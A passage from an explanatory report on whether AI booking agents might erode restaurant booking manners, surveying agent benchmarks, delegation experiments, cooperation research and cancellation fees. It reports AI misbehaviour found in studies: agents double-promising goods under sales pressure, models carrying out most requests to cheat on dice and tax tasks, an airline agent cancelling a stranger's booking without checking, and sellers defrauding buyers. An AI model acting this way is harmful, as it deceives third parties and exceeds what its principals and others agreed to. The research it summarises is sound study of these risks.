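In a smaller set of runs with GPT-6-Luna, telling the agents which earlier changes had broken another team's software reduced the share of harmful favours on these tasks from 43.9 to 20.7 per cent, while the total number of favours rose. A restaurant or platform could send similar messages about tables that stayed empty. The experiment suggests this might help, though feedback did not prevent all the harm.

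### Tests that reward service to the user

Microsoft has built two tests that resemble an agent's everyday work more closely than the games do. In both, the main measure of success is what the agent achieves for its user.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. In one version the businesses are Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent looks for one that offers, say, crispy flautas and live music, talks to the restaurants' agents and places an order. The customer's score is

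value of the meal × fit − price,

where *fit* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers add up these scores to get consumer welfare and compare it with the best possible total.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that total when the search tool gave them the three best matches. Agents chose worse from longer lists. With 100 results instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first offer, so a fast reply gave a restaurant 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did. A small restaurant whose owner answers messages after lunch could lose business to a worse one that replies in a second, but the test measures only the customer's loss.

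The simulated restaurants have menus, prices and amenities, but no limit on the number of tables. One model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes placed orders indiscriminately, much as an agent might book several restaurants at once. This lowered its score because every order cost money. The same scoring formula would not penalise an agent for making ten free reservations.

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents on arranging meetings and haggling over a purchase. Its main score is the share of the available gain that the agent wins for its user. In the calendar task, the user and the other person have opposite preferences about when to meet, so an agent can raise its score only by giving the other person a less convenient meeting time. A second score measures whether the agent worked competently, for instance by checking the calendar and making a counter-offer.

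By this standard, recent models were too accommodating. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always reached an agreement, but in the haggling task they gave almost all the gain to the seller. Explicitly telling them to fight for the user helped somewhat. This is a failure for a buyer who pays too much, but it offers restaurants some reassurance, because agents that bargain this badly do not seem to defend their users' interests ruthlessly.

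Developers are trying to change that. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) adapts both Microsoft tasks to train small models as tougher negotiators. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to keep users' secrets and resist manipulation, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected this kind of loyalty. Most people would want an agent to keep their secrets, but training agents only on what they win for users gives them no reason to consider what other people lose. Microsoft Research acknowledges a related gap in its test, which treats every counterparty alike and leaves out long-term relationships.

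The startup Wajo's test of everyday errands has a similar limit, because an agent that booked an extra table would pass if its user had approved it. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which puts agents in a simulated world of restaurants, shops and clinics with their own websites and phone lines. It scores how many errands an agent completes and whether it does anything the user did not agree to. Wajo's own assistant completed 71 per cent of its errands, while OpenClaw, which had fewer tools, completed 42 per cent of the errands given to both. The graders inspect each business's records, so they could catch an extra table that an agent booked without permission.

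### Tests that count harm to others

A few tests count harm to people other than the user. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which agents buy and sell for individuals, and it records failures such as promising the same item to several buyers. A diner who books tables at two restaurants for the same evening makes a similar double promise.

The researchers ran the market once without sales targets and once with targets and deadlines. In the second run, all five models made more attempts to promise an item twice, although nothing in the prompt asked them to break the rules. These attempts rose from 71 to 107 in total, but much of the increase came from extra trading. The number of deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, so attempts per 100 deals went up only from 4.9 to 5.6.

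The buyers still fared worse under pressure. The share of completed purchases linked to a seller's failure rose from 14 to 19 per cent, and nearly all of the purchases in that 19 per cent involved an item that the seller had also promised to someone else. A user who says "get me a table by six o'clock, whatever it takes" puts an agent under comparable pressure. But the goods in *BazaarBench* can be sold only once, whereas a restaurant may refill a table if the diner cancels in time.

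*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) includes a case that resembles the Melbourne gym incident. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking that turns out to belong to somebody else. One system cancelled it without checking, which the researchers scored as harm, and another refused. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests delivery, in-store and travel-booking agents. Respect for social norms is one of the principles behind the tests, but they measure how often deliberate attacks make agents break the rules.

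None of these tests measures how many tables an agent books for each dinner its user eats, or how many of the extra tables stay empty. An agent could therefore do well on all of them and still hold three tables for one dinner until that evening.

### From the games to a restaurant

Defecting looks both easier and harder in the games than it is in booking. The games have few players, so each player gets back a noticeable part of whatever it gives up, such as 23 per cent of each token in the seven-player common-pot game. In the invented town, a diner who gives up a spare booking gets back almost none of what the town saves, so a selfish agent would have even less reason for restraint there.

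The games give the agent a tempting chance to defect in every round. An agent asked to "book a table for two on Friday" may book one table and stop, because nobody has mentioned a backup reservation. Defection rates in a one-shot dilemma therefore can't predict how often real agents double-book. They are more informative about how an agent behaves when it already knows that a backup would help its user.

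Prompts may matter as much as the choice of model. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents sold services whose quality buyers could not judge. Over repeated rounds, sellers told to be selfish, or given no preference, kept defrauding their customers, while those told to value fairness or the total benefit rarely did. Users don't normally see the standing instructions a developer gives a booking agent, and one sentence in them could change how millions of agents behave.

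Most of the models in these studies are also out of date. The newest, such as GPT-6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, appear only in the study of favours. In 2024 many models emptied the lake of fish because they couldn't predict the consequences. By 2026 models often explained correctly why defecting would benefit them. Further progress should make agents better at noticing that a spare table is useful, but also at following an instruction not to hold one.

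Games with a limited number of places are somewhat more like a full restaurant. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. When places were scarce, more sophisticated groups overloaded it more often than a simple group did. But the designer had set the simple agents to try exactly as often as capacity allowed, and a diner's agent could not know how often that is. The agents counted as winners in an overloaded round were those that stayed away, so they are more like people who ate at home than people who got a table. The models were also very small by current standards, although Johnson cites a test in which larger ones did even worse. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that language-model agents coordinated no better than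 people or simple programs in a related game about a crowded bar.

The most important omission from nearly all these games is the user. The researchers wrote the agent's instructions, and no user decided how hard it should push or felt embarrassed by what it did. A real diner might tell an agent to hold only one table, or ask it to do something she would be ashamed to do herself. Experiments in which people delegate to machines can test which is more common.

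## Experiments on how delegation changes people's conduct and norms

The fear that agents will make people less considerate when they book restaurants rests on four claims. The first is that users ask an agent to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. The second is that people lose the habit of giving way to one another as software takes over small decisions. The third is that people who don't use AI expect less of others who might be using it, and show less restraint in return. The fourth is that bad behaviour spreads to people who see it and would otherwise have behaved well. Researchers have tested each claim separately, but never in a restaurant.

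### Asking a machine to cheat

A diner who calls to cancel a table she never needed has to talk to the host and see herself as someone who does this. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, call this a moral cost. They suggest that machines lower it because a user may get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it, and because a machine is less likely than a human assistant to refuse.

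In the main test, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report them. Some gave the program exact rules, such as "if the roll is a two, report a five". Others chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. A third group set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

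| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through exact rules | About 75% |
| Through a choice of examples | About 50% |
| Through a goal set on a dial | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those assigned to a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same as in the first study.

The figure for the dial exaggerates how dishonest participants were, because Köbis and colleagues counted them as honest only if they chose the "accuracy" end. People turning the dial at random would have been counted as honest one time in seven (14 per cent). But the main findings held when the researchers also compared the numbers that participants or their programs reported.

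Booking agents take instructions in ordinary language, so a user can give an exact rule, such as "Hold three tables and cancel two at seven", or a vague goal, such as "Keep my options open on Friday". The vague goal is more like the dial, because the user can leave the unpleasant part to the agent. When 390 people wrote instructions for the dice task in their own words, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, while independent readers put the share at 40 per cent. Participants asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. People may therefore be less tempted to cheat when using a chat window than when using the dial, though a developer could bring the dial back by adding a setting called "maximise flexibility".

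Machines and people differed much more in how they responded to these instructions. The researchers paid another 975 people to act as assistants, with a bonus for following instructions. Across the dice task and a later one about tax, people carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, while language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now old, so the percentages may not apply to agents in late 2026.

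Reminders that dishonesty is wrong had little effect on the three newer models. An explicit ban on misreporting dice rolls, added to the end of the user's request, worked best. Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging because someone would have to write a separate ban for every task. That is less of a problem for restaurant bookings, where a few bans might cover most of the harm.

The tax task is closer to booking because cheating takes money from someone else. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35 per cent of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human assistant to declare 85.0 per cent. For every $100 earned, the charity would receive about 70 cents less with the machine than with the human assistant.

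After both doing the tasks themselves and delegating them, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do them themselves in future. That is reassuring, but the preference may not extend to restaurant bookings, because reporting dice rolls takes seconds and finding a table on a Friday can take an hour. In a supplementary study, participants who chose an assistant by looking at its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Diners who choose between agents by results might similarly favour one that holds spare tables.

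Unlike cheating at dice, which is plainly dishonest, making a spare booking may break no stated rule, and some diners see nothing wrong with it. Those diners feel no guilt that an agent could reduce, so delegating only saves them effort. In the invented town, that saving was enough to cause the damage.

### Cars that brake and cars that steer

Automation may also affect how people treat each other when nobody is trying to cheat. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) describes experiments with 150 pairs of people. Each person drove a small robot car over the internet towards their partner's car on a single-lane road. Drivers earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly. A driver who pulled off the road to let the other pass lost 75 per cent of her speed, but if neither pulled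 off, the cars crashed.

Suppose a driver who gives way gets 2 points, whatever the other driver does. A driver who keeps going gets 3 if the other gives way, but if neither does, they crash and both get 0. Over ten rounds with the same partner, the best fair arrangement is to take turns giving way, which gives each driver an average of 2.5 points per round.

Some cars braked automatically before a collision, which left the drivers to decide who should give way. Others steered themselves off the road at the last moment. Half the pairs in the main experiment could send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!".

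| Help from the car | Rounds in which only one driver gave way, without messages | Rounds spent taking turns, without messages | Rounds spent taking turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Automatic steering removed the reason to be polite and give way. If both drivers went straight, the cars swerved and each driver got about 2 points instead of 0, so going straight was never worse than giving way, and nearly everyone did it. Drivers also sent fewer messages, and often received them only after the cars had passed.

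Incentives don't seem to be the whole explanation. Some cars both braked and steered automatically, and the delay made going straight more costly than giving way. Taking turns would again have paid best, but pairs who could send messages took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 24.7 per cent in ordinary cars. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people stopped seeing the road as a problem they shared.

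The drivers with automatic steering crashed less and earned about 12.5 cents more per round than drivers without help, so the loss of courtesy hurt nobody in the experiment. A spare booking is different because it harms the restaurant and other diners.

The most worrying result for booking norms comes from 15 pairs who drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. They did not give way significantly more often after the researchers turned it off, whereas pairs who started without automatic steering changed their behaviour quickly once they received it. This suggests that courtesy is easier to lose than to regain, but 15 pairs are too few to rule out a partial recovery, and five rounds may have been too short for one.

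Booking agents could work either way. An agent that tells its user on Thursday that she holds two tables and asks which one to release leaves the decision with her, like automatic braking. An agent that keeps both without telling her and releases one just before a fee is due is more like automatic steering, and she never has to think about the restaurant. The comparison is limited because the drivers faced the same partner ten times, whereas a diner never meets the couple who wanted her table and can't take turns with them.

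### When other people may be using AI

Agents could also affect diners who never use one. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), people at the University of Bonn played two games in groups of four. The main comparison involved 161 participants who were not allowed to use AI. About half learned that no one in their group could use it, and the rest learned that some members might be using it.

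The first was a version of the common-pot game that researchers have also given to language models. Each player had 20 tokens, and each token put into the pot left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 tokens better off. Participants who knew that nobody could use AI gave 9.53 tokens on average, and those who thought others might use it gave 7.39.

That is a fall of about 22 per cent. The paper gives 29 per cent, because it divides the difference by the smaller figure.

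The second game rewarded coordination. Each player chose how much effort to put into a shared project, which paid everyone according to the *lowest* effort in the group. Average effort fell by about 18 per cent, from 12.62 to 10.4, when AI use was possible. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected possible AI use to help, because a well-advised player should see that everyone gains if all choose high effort.

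The experiment also measured something very close to a social norm by asking participants to guess what the others in their group would consider an appropriate contribution to the pot. The average guess was 8.64 tokens when nobody could use AI and 6.61 when others might be using it. Participants' own views of what was appropriate and their predictions of what others would give fell by less, and those differences could easily be due to chance. Participants also felt less close to group members who might be using AI.

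Their basic attitudes to cooperation changed less. Between 73 and 80 per cent were conditional cooperators in both conditions, with no significant difference. But conditional cooperators matched others' contributions less fully when their group might include AI users.

The evidence is thin. The difference in contributions only just passed a one-sided statistical test, and each game was played once. The participants who gave less had also learned that others might use a tool that they couldn't, and some may have resented this unequal rule more than they resented the AI.

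Results from other experiments are mixed. Atella-Suri and Kube cite Shen and colleagues (2025), who gave only one player an AI adviser and found no significant change in overall cooperation. They also cite Dvorak and colleagues (2025), who found that people cooperated less when they knew an AI was deciding for their partner, but not when they were unsure. Most diners are unsure whether other bookings come from agents.

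AI advice is not necessarily selfish. Atella-Suri and Kube described the pot game to two chatbots 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast did so 43 times and recommended giving everything 54 times. A player who expects AI users to be selfish could therefore be right or wrong, depending on which chatbot those users consult.

### How defection spreads

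Even if agents make only a few people less considerate, others may follow their example. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used the same pot game to measure how many people would do so. Each of 44 students filled in a table of how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token and so on up to 20. One player in each group had to give the amount listed in their table, and the tokens were worth real money, so false answers could be costly.

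Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing, regardless of what the others did. Another 14 per cent matched the others up to about half their tokens and then gave less as the others gave more.

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and Fischbacher and colleagues predicted that this would make contributions "spiral downwards" if the game continued. If everyone started at 10 tokens and then gave nine-tenths of what they saw others give in the previous round, each would give only 3.9 tokens by the tenth round, even though none of them was a complete free-rider.

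In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 people play a public goods game for ten rounds, mixing the groups each time. Contributions fell in all six sessions. Participants based their expectations partly on what others had just given and partly on what they had expected before, and then tended to give a little less than they expected from others. In simulations based on these results, contributions declined even when nobody was a pure free-rider.

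People also differ in how much bad behaviour they will tolerate before they join in. Among ten diners who use the same few restaurants, for example, the least patient might stop cancelling promptly once she knows of one other diner who doesn't. The next stops once he knows of two, and so on up to the ninth, who keeps cancelling promptly until all nine others have stopped. The tenth diner's agent keeps unwanted tables until seven in the evening, whatever anyone else does.

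In the first month, only the agent's user cancels late. The least patient diner starts cancelling late in the second month, the next least patient in the third, and by the tenth month everyone does.

Now suppose the second diner is slightly more patient and would stop only after three others had. The average number of late cancellers that the nine diners will tolerate rises only from 5 to 5.1, but the outcome is very different.

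| Month | Late cancellers in the original group | Late cancellers with one more patient diner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |

Two towns with almost identical manners could react to the same agent in opposite ways, and a survey of average attitudes would not show which town was at risk.

People's beliefs about how others behave matter as much as the behaviour itself. In the more patient group, two diners cancel late. If an alarming news story convinces the others that three do, two more will start cancelling late, and the rest will follow month by month. Because diners can't see one another's cancellations, agents can misbehave unnoticed without eroding good manners, but people must rely on rumour and headlines to judge what others do.

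In this example, the damage is easy to undo. If the tenth diner gives up the agent, the most patient of the others sees only eight late cancellers and starts cancelling promptly again. The next most patient then sees seven and does the same, and so on until everyone cancels promptly. Real people may take longer, as the drivers did after they lost automatic steering.

Diners may also blame other people for what agents do. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues studied this with a trust game in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*. A player could hand 10 points to one of two candidates, who received three times as much and decided how much to return. In some groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, but the players didn't know this. The bots returned 19.1 points on average, and the human candidates returned 11.4.

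The players gave people credit for the bots' generosity. By the last round, they expected human candidates to return 13.7 points, but the humans returned only 9.7. If the same confusion works in reverse, a restaurant or diner who sees agents' late cancellations under real people's names will conclude that people have become less considerate. That belief could start a cascade even if people had not changed.

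In the experiment, human candidates who competed with generous bots were no more generous than those in groups without bots, which suggests that imitation has limits. People may copy bad examples more readily than good ones, but this study did not test that. Labelling the bots made players avoid them at first but helped players judge them more accurately over time.

### A promise to call

*The Science and Practice of Persuasion* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2002) describes how Gordon Sinclair, who owned a restaurant in Chicago, reduced no-shows by changing what his receptionists said. When they ended each call with "Please call if you have to change your plans", about 30 per cent of the people who called to book neither came nor cancelled. He had them ask instead, "Will you please call if you have a change to your plans?" and wait for an answer. No-shows fell to 10 per cent.

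Cialdini and Goldstein attribute this to people's wish to act consistently with what they have said. That is plausible, but the story is an anecdote from one restaurant, with no comparison group. Most restaurants also couldn't achieve so large a fall in no-shows, because booking companies usually record rates of only 2 to 5 per cent.

*Gordon cuts no-shows with mind over matter* (Frewin, 2001) reports mixed reactions to the story among British restaurateurs. One said he would try it. Shaun Hill, who ran the Merchant House in Ludlow, thought Sinclair could be tougher and get the no-show rate down to 5 per cent. When Hill called people who hadn't turned up, they were usually astounded and thought him rude.

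When an agent calls the restaurant, the agent answers the receptionist's question, so the user has promised nothing and may never learn of the question. If the technique works because people feel bound by their own words, it should lose most of its effect when an agent makes the call.

An agent could pass the question on to the user before it books. It is unknown whether tapping "yes" on a phone binds people as much as saying it to a receptionist. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that people cheated less after committing to an honesty oath, but that a commitment to another individual made no difference. A promise to cancel has elements of both, so the result doesn't settle whether such a promise would change behavior.

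The agent could also keep the promise itself, as long as it knows that the plans have changed and its user doesn't want to keep the table as an option.

Sinclair's question can't be essential to good manners, because online booking forms removed the conversation years before agents did, and no-shows did not clearly rise. Reminders and bans may have made up for the promise diners no longer made.

An agent can also shield its user from disapproval. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that norms among strangers depend on shared patterns of approval and disapproval. When Dave Strauss of Bouchon Racine told an AI caller never to ring again, the diner who sent it may never have found out that he was annoyed. A human assistant would probably have mentioned it. If agents never pass on complaints,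 their users can go on thinking nobody minds.

### Separate norms for machines

Other research gives reasons to doubt that agents will generally make people less cooperative. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review the evidence in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* and find that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. The effect depends on the incentives, how the machine behaves and what people believe about it.

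People often apply different norms to machines. Yasseri and colleagues describe a "machine penalty": people tend to cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. They also feel less guilty about exploiting one. A diner who applies different norms to agents and people might disregard an agent's late cancellation and still cancel promptly herself. The cascade would then never start. But this protection works only if she can tell which bookings come from agents.

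Separate norms could also hurt restaurants that use software to answer their phones. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a study by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. A diner might therefore feel less bound by a promise to a restaurant's voice AI than by the same promise to Sinclair's receptionist.

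In the work that cites Cohn, delegation made people *more* cooperative in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which group members may lose the money they kept for themselves if they don't raise enough together. One possible reason is that people who instruct an agent in advance are less tempted to hold back at the last moment. Similarly, a diner who decides on Monday that her agent should release any spare table by Thursday might behave better than one who decides on Friday afternoon.

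Delegating to people has caused trouble too. The same work cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants chose other people to divide money on their behalf. Participants tended to pick those who would give away the least, and donations fell. Some of the harm from booking agents may therefore come from having any assistant at all. Concierges and personal secretaries have always let a few diners avoid dealing with the restaurant themselves, and agents make this possible for millions.

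### Trials with missed appointments

The nearest field evidence on booking norms comes from healthcare, where missed appointments resemble restaurant no-shows. *Stating Appointment Costs in SMS Reminders Reduces Missed Hospital Appointments* describes randomised trials of different text messages. In the first trial, of 10,111 appointments, patients who received the usual reminder missed 11.1 per cent of theirs. Stating the cost of a missed appointment in the reminder cut this to 8.4 per cent.

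A message about social norms was less successful. Patients who received it missed 10.0 per cent of appointments, which was not significantly different from the usual rate, but they cancelled about 10.5 per cent instead of 8.8 per cent. That would help a restaurant if the cancellations came early enough to refill the tables.

In *Using Nudges to Reduce Missed Appointments in Primary Care and Mental Health*, a larger trial, none of the messages significantly changed how many appointments patients missed. In primary care, patients missed 11.9 per cent of appointments with the usual letter or message and 12.1 per cent with one about social norms. Norms may still affect whether patients turn up, but a sentence in a reminder doesn't reliably strengthen them. A similar sentence would probably affect diners even less if it went to an agent that never showed it to them.

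Neither trial involved agents, and there seems to be no field study of whether diners' manners change as agents spread. The laboratory evidence is strongest for the claims that some ways of instructing a machine lead people to ask for more cheating, and that many people cooperate less when they see others cooperate less. The evidence is much weaker, and sometimes conflicting, for the claims that automation weakens courtesy and that people hold back when others may be using AI. Nobody has tested whether one effect leads to the next, for instance whether diners notice late cancellations by agents and then start cancelling late themselves.

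Researchers could begin with the question that the Bonn participants answered, asking diners how many tables they think *other people* consider it acceptable to hold for one evening, and how late it is acceptable to cancel. Muse's calling feature covers only American businesses so far, so researchers could still survey British diners before it arrives and again a year after. If their answers changed more than those of diners in a country without the feature, and their late cancellations also rose, that would be the first direct evidence that agents were weakening the norm.

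## Deposits, fees, lotteries and limits on bookings

A restaurant that can't tell which bookings come from agents can still change its terms for everyone, including diners who have never used an agent. It can charge for late cancellations, take money in advance, accept more bookings than it has tables, draw lots for popular tables, or limit how many bookings each person may hold.

### What a spare booking should cost

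Suppose a restaurant loses £60 of margin on each empty table and refills half of the tables that diners cancel about two hours before dinner. Each of these late cancellations then costs it £30 on average. In the invented town, a spare booking was worth £5 to a diner whose agent did the work. If she cancels it late half the time, and otherwise early enough to do no harm, each spare booking costs £15 on average. Diners bear £8 of this, as before, through higher prices and fewer open tables, and the restaurant bears the other £7.

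A cancellation fee of *f* pounds lowers the value of the spare booking from 5 to 5 − *f*/2, because she pays it only half the time. A £10 fee therefore removes the whole gain.

With a £30 fee, the diner pays £15 on average for each spare booking, which is what the booking costs the restaurant, so she will hold one only if it is worth more to her than the harm it does. A diner waiting to hear whether her sister's flight will land in time might value a second, later table at £20. She keeps it and comes out £5 ahead on average, and the restaurant loses nothing. With a £10 fee she would also keep it, but she would pay only £5 on average, leaving the restaurant £10 short. With a £60 fee she would pay £30 on average, so she would give the table up, although she would have been willing to cover the restaurant's £15 loss.

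Many restaurants charge less than this, or nothing. SevenRooms, which sells booking software, says only 22 per cent of its American venues charge a cancellation fee, though the average fee is $52. In South Korea, the official standard for settling disputes used to cap no-show penalties at 10 per cent of the bill. According to Asia Business Daily's *I Prepared Everything but Lost 440,000 Won*, the cap is now 20 per cent for ordinary restaurants and 40 per cent for those that prepare food for each booking. On a £100 table, the old cap would have allowed a £10 penalty, just enough to deter the ordinary spare booking. The new cap for ordinary restaurants would allow £20, which still wouldn't cover the £30 loss.

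At the Wharton business school, Jaelynn Oh and Xuanming Su modelled skipped reservations and found that the most profitable penalty was higher than most restaurants charge. Knowledge at Wharton's *A carrots and sticks approach to dealing with skipped reservations* reports that they also recommend rewarding diners who turn up. Diners who book risk a penalty that walk-ins don't, so they need something in return, such as a discount.

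The £30 loss also depends on whether anyone else wants the table. Oddle found that only 135 of 138,781 cancellations in Singapore came when the time slot was at least 80 per cent full. If the restaurant had spare seats anyway, the right fee is close to zero. Oddle's measure probably understates the harm, because it misses diners who had already seen a full booking page and gone elsewhere, and a restaurant that keeps half its seats for walk-ins might never count as 80 per cent full. Still, the finding is a good reason to charge for Friday evening bookings and not for Monday lunch.

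### Agents and the cancellation deadline

Most fees apply only after a deadline. OpenTable tells restaurants that the usual cut-off for refunding a deposit is 24 to 48 hours before the booking. People forget these deadlines, but an agent can cancel every spare booking a minute before the fee applies and pay nothing.

Deciding a day early makes the spare booking worth a little less to the agent's user, say £3 instead of £5. With a day's notice, the restaurant fails to refill the table only one time in ten, so it loses £6 on average. The agent has reduced the harm, but the spare booking still costs the restaurant twice what the user gains.

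A fee that rises as dinner approaches deals with this. In the table below, the rising fee is £60 multiplied by the chance that the restaurant table will stay empty.

| Notice | Chance of an empty table | Fixed fee, 24-hour deadline | Rising fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0% | £0 | £0 |
| Two days | 5% | £0 | £3 |
| Just over 24 hours | 10% | £0 | £6 |
| Six hours | 25% | £30 | £15 |
| Two hours | 50% | £30 | £30 |
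| None (no-show) | 100% | £30 | £60 |

Holding the spare booking until the day before now costs £6 and brings in £3, so the agent cancels it sooner. If the fee rises in small steps, an agent that cancels just before an increase saves only a pound or two. Tables also become available gradually, while diners are still looking for them, instead of all at once.

An agent can easily track a fee that changes by the hour, but few people would want to. Such a fee is therefore harder on diners who book for themselves. It is also hard on people whose plans change late through no fault of their own, such as nurses on call and parents of small children.

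Resos has published the timing of 566,049 cancellations, which gives some idea of whether diners already wait until just before a deadline to cancel. About 11.6 per cent came between 24 and 48 hours before the booking, or 0.5 per cent an hour. The rate was 0.9 per cent an hour between six and 24 hours before, and 8.7 per cent an hour in the last two hours. These broad bands show no rush to cancel just before the 24-hour mark, though many of the restaurants probably charged no fee. If agents started exploiting deadlines, cancellations would cluster in the last hour before each restaurant's own cut-off. A platform could look for this without knowing which bookings came from agents.

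### Field evidence on fees and deposits

In *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of fining non-attendance at public hospitals*, Blæhr, Væggemose and Søgaard (2018) tested a no-show fine at an orthopaedic clinic in a Danish hospital. They randomly divided 6,746 appointments into two groups. In one group, the appointment letter warned patients that they would be fined 250 kroner (€34) if they missed the appointment without giving notice. Patients in both groups missed 5 per cent of the appointments that had not been cancelled.

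The scheme also cost about 25,700 kroner to administer. Patients paid only 27 of the 130 fines, a total of 6,750 kroner, before the clinic passed the rest to the tax authorities. Staff spent almost 12 minutes on each fine, about half of that on questions and complaints. A restaurant that already holds a diner's card can collect more reliably, so the trial may underestimate how well a restaurant fee would work. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

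Older clinic studies found larger effects but had weaker designs. In one, described in *To charge or not to charge*, missed appointments at a mental health clinic fell from 20.1 to 9.27 per cent after a $30 fine. But the figures cover only patients who had already missed more than two appointments, and people chosen for an unusually bad record tend to improve anyway. *Impact of Patient‐Directed Financial Penalties on Appointment Non‐Adherence Rates* (Forbes, Karpov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of missed appointments at an American clinic for high-risk pregnancies barely changed after a penalty began in May 2020. The pandemic began at almost the same time, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

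The evidence from restaurants is weaker. Crasqui, a restaurant described in the Star Tribune, had 100 reservations one Valentine's Day and served about 65 diners. Its owner introduced a cancellation fee of $25 a person, still had a night with 15 no-shows, and raised the fee to $40. Without the number of bookings on the night with 15 no-shows, it is unclear whether the $25 fee reduced the no-show rate.

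*Deposits* (Lim, 2025) gives figures for restaurants that use booking software sold by Lim's company, Oddle. Of every 1,000 people who looked at a booking page that asked for a deposit, 180 booked and 32 of those cancelled. Without a deposit, 270 booked and 59 cancelled. Deposits went with 46 per cent fewer cancellations, but also 30 per cent fewer diners.

Lim concludes that restaurants should ask for deposits only when they expect to be full. That is sensible, but his comparison doesn't control for other differences between restaurants. Those that ask for deposits are probably more expensive, which would put off some visitors anyway. Losing diners also matters less to a restaurant with 140 seats that would fill without them.

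| Setting | Charge | Without the charge | With the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish clinic, randomised (Blæhr and colleagues) | €34 fine | 4.9% missed | 5.0% missed |
| US pregnancy clinic (Forbes and colleagues) | Penalty from May 2020 | 11.1% missed | 10.6% missed |
| Mental health clinic, repeat offenders (*To charge or not to charge*) | $30 fine | 20.1% missed | 9.3% missed |
| Singapore-based booking firm (Lim) | Deposit | 22% cancelled | 18% cancelled |

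Kim, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Restaurant Cancellation Policies and No-Show Awareness Campaigns*, found the same trade-off in three experiments. Strict policies and complicated ways of cancelling made people less likely to say they would miss a booking, but also less likely to say they would make one. A complicated cancellation form would not deter an agent, so it would soon deter only people who don't have an agent.

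Resos, which sells deposit tools, says it publishes no figure for how much deposits change behaviour and would not vouch for one. It does report that bookings with a text-message reminder had a 16 per cent lower no-show rate than other bookings at the same restaurants. This is only a correlation, but reminders cost diners nothing.

Full prepayment means diners can no longer hold a table and cancel for free. The consultancy IntoTheMinds looked at 39 of the world's top 100 restaurants and found that 92 per cent asked for a card deposit and a third asked for full payment for the menu in advance. Diners won't hold a spare table at Alchemist in Copenhagen, where they prepay about €2,000 a head, but few neighbourhood bistros could ask for similar prepayment.

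Fees and deposits fall hardest on people with little money to spare. Someone who can't tie up £60 for a month can't book, even if she always turns up, and neither can someone without a bank card. Fees and deposits also hurt a small restaurant if it has empty tables to fill, or if its owner has to answer every disputed charge between lunch and dinner service.

### When a fine makes things worse

In 1998 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For four weeks they only counted the parents who collected their children after closing time. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for parents more than ten minutes late, and withdrew it 12 weeks later. The averages below come from the counts for each centre in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000).

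| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
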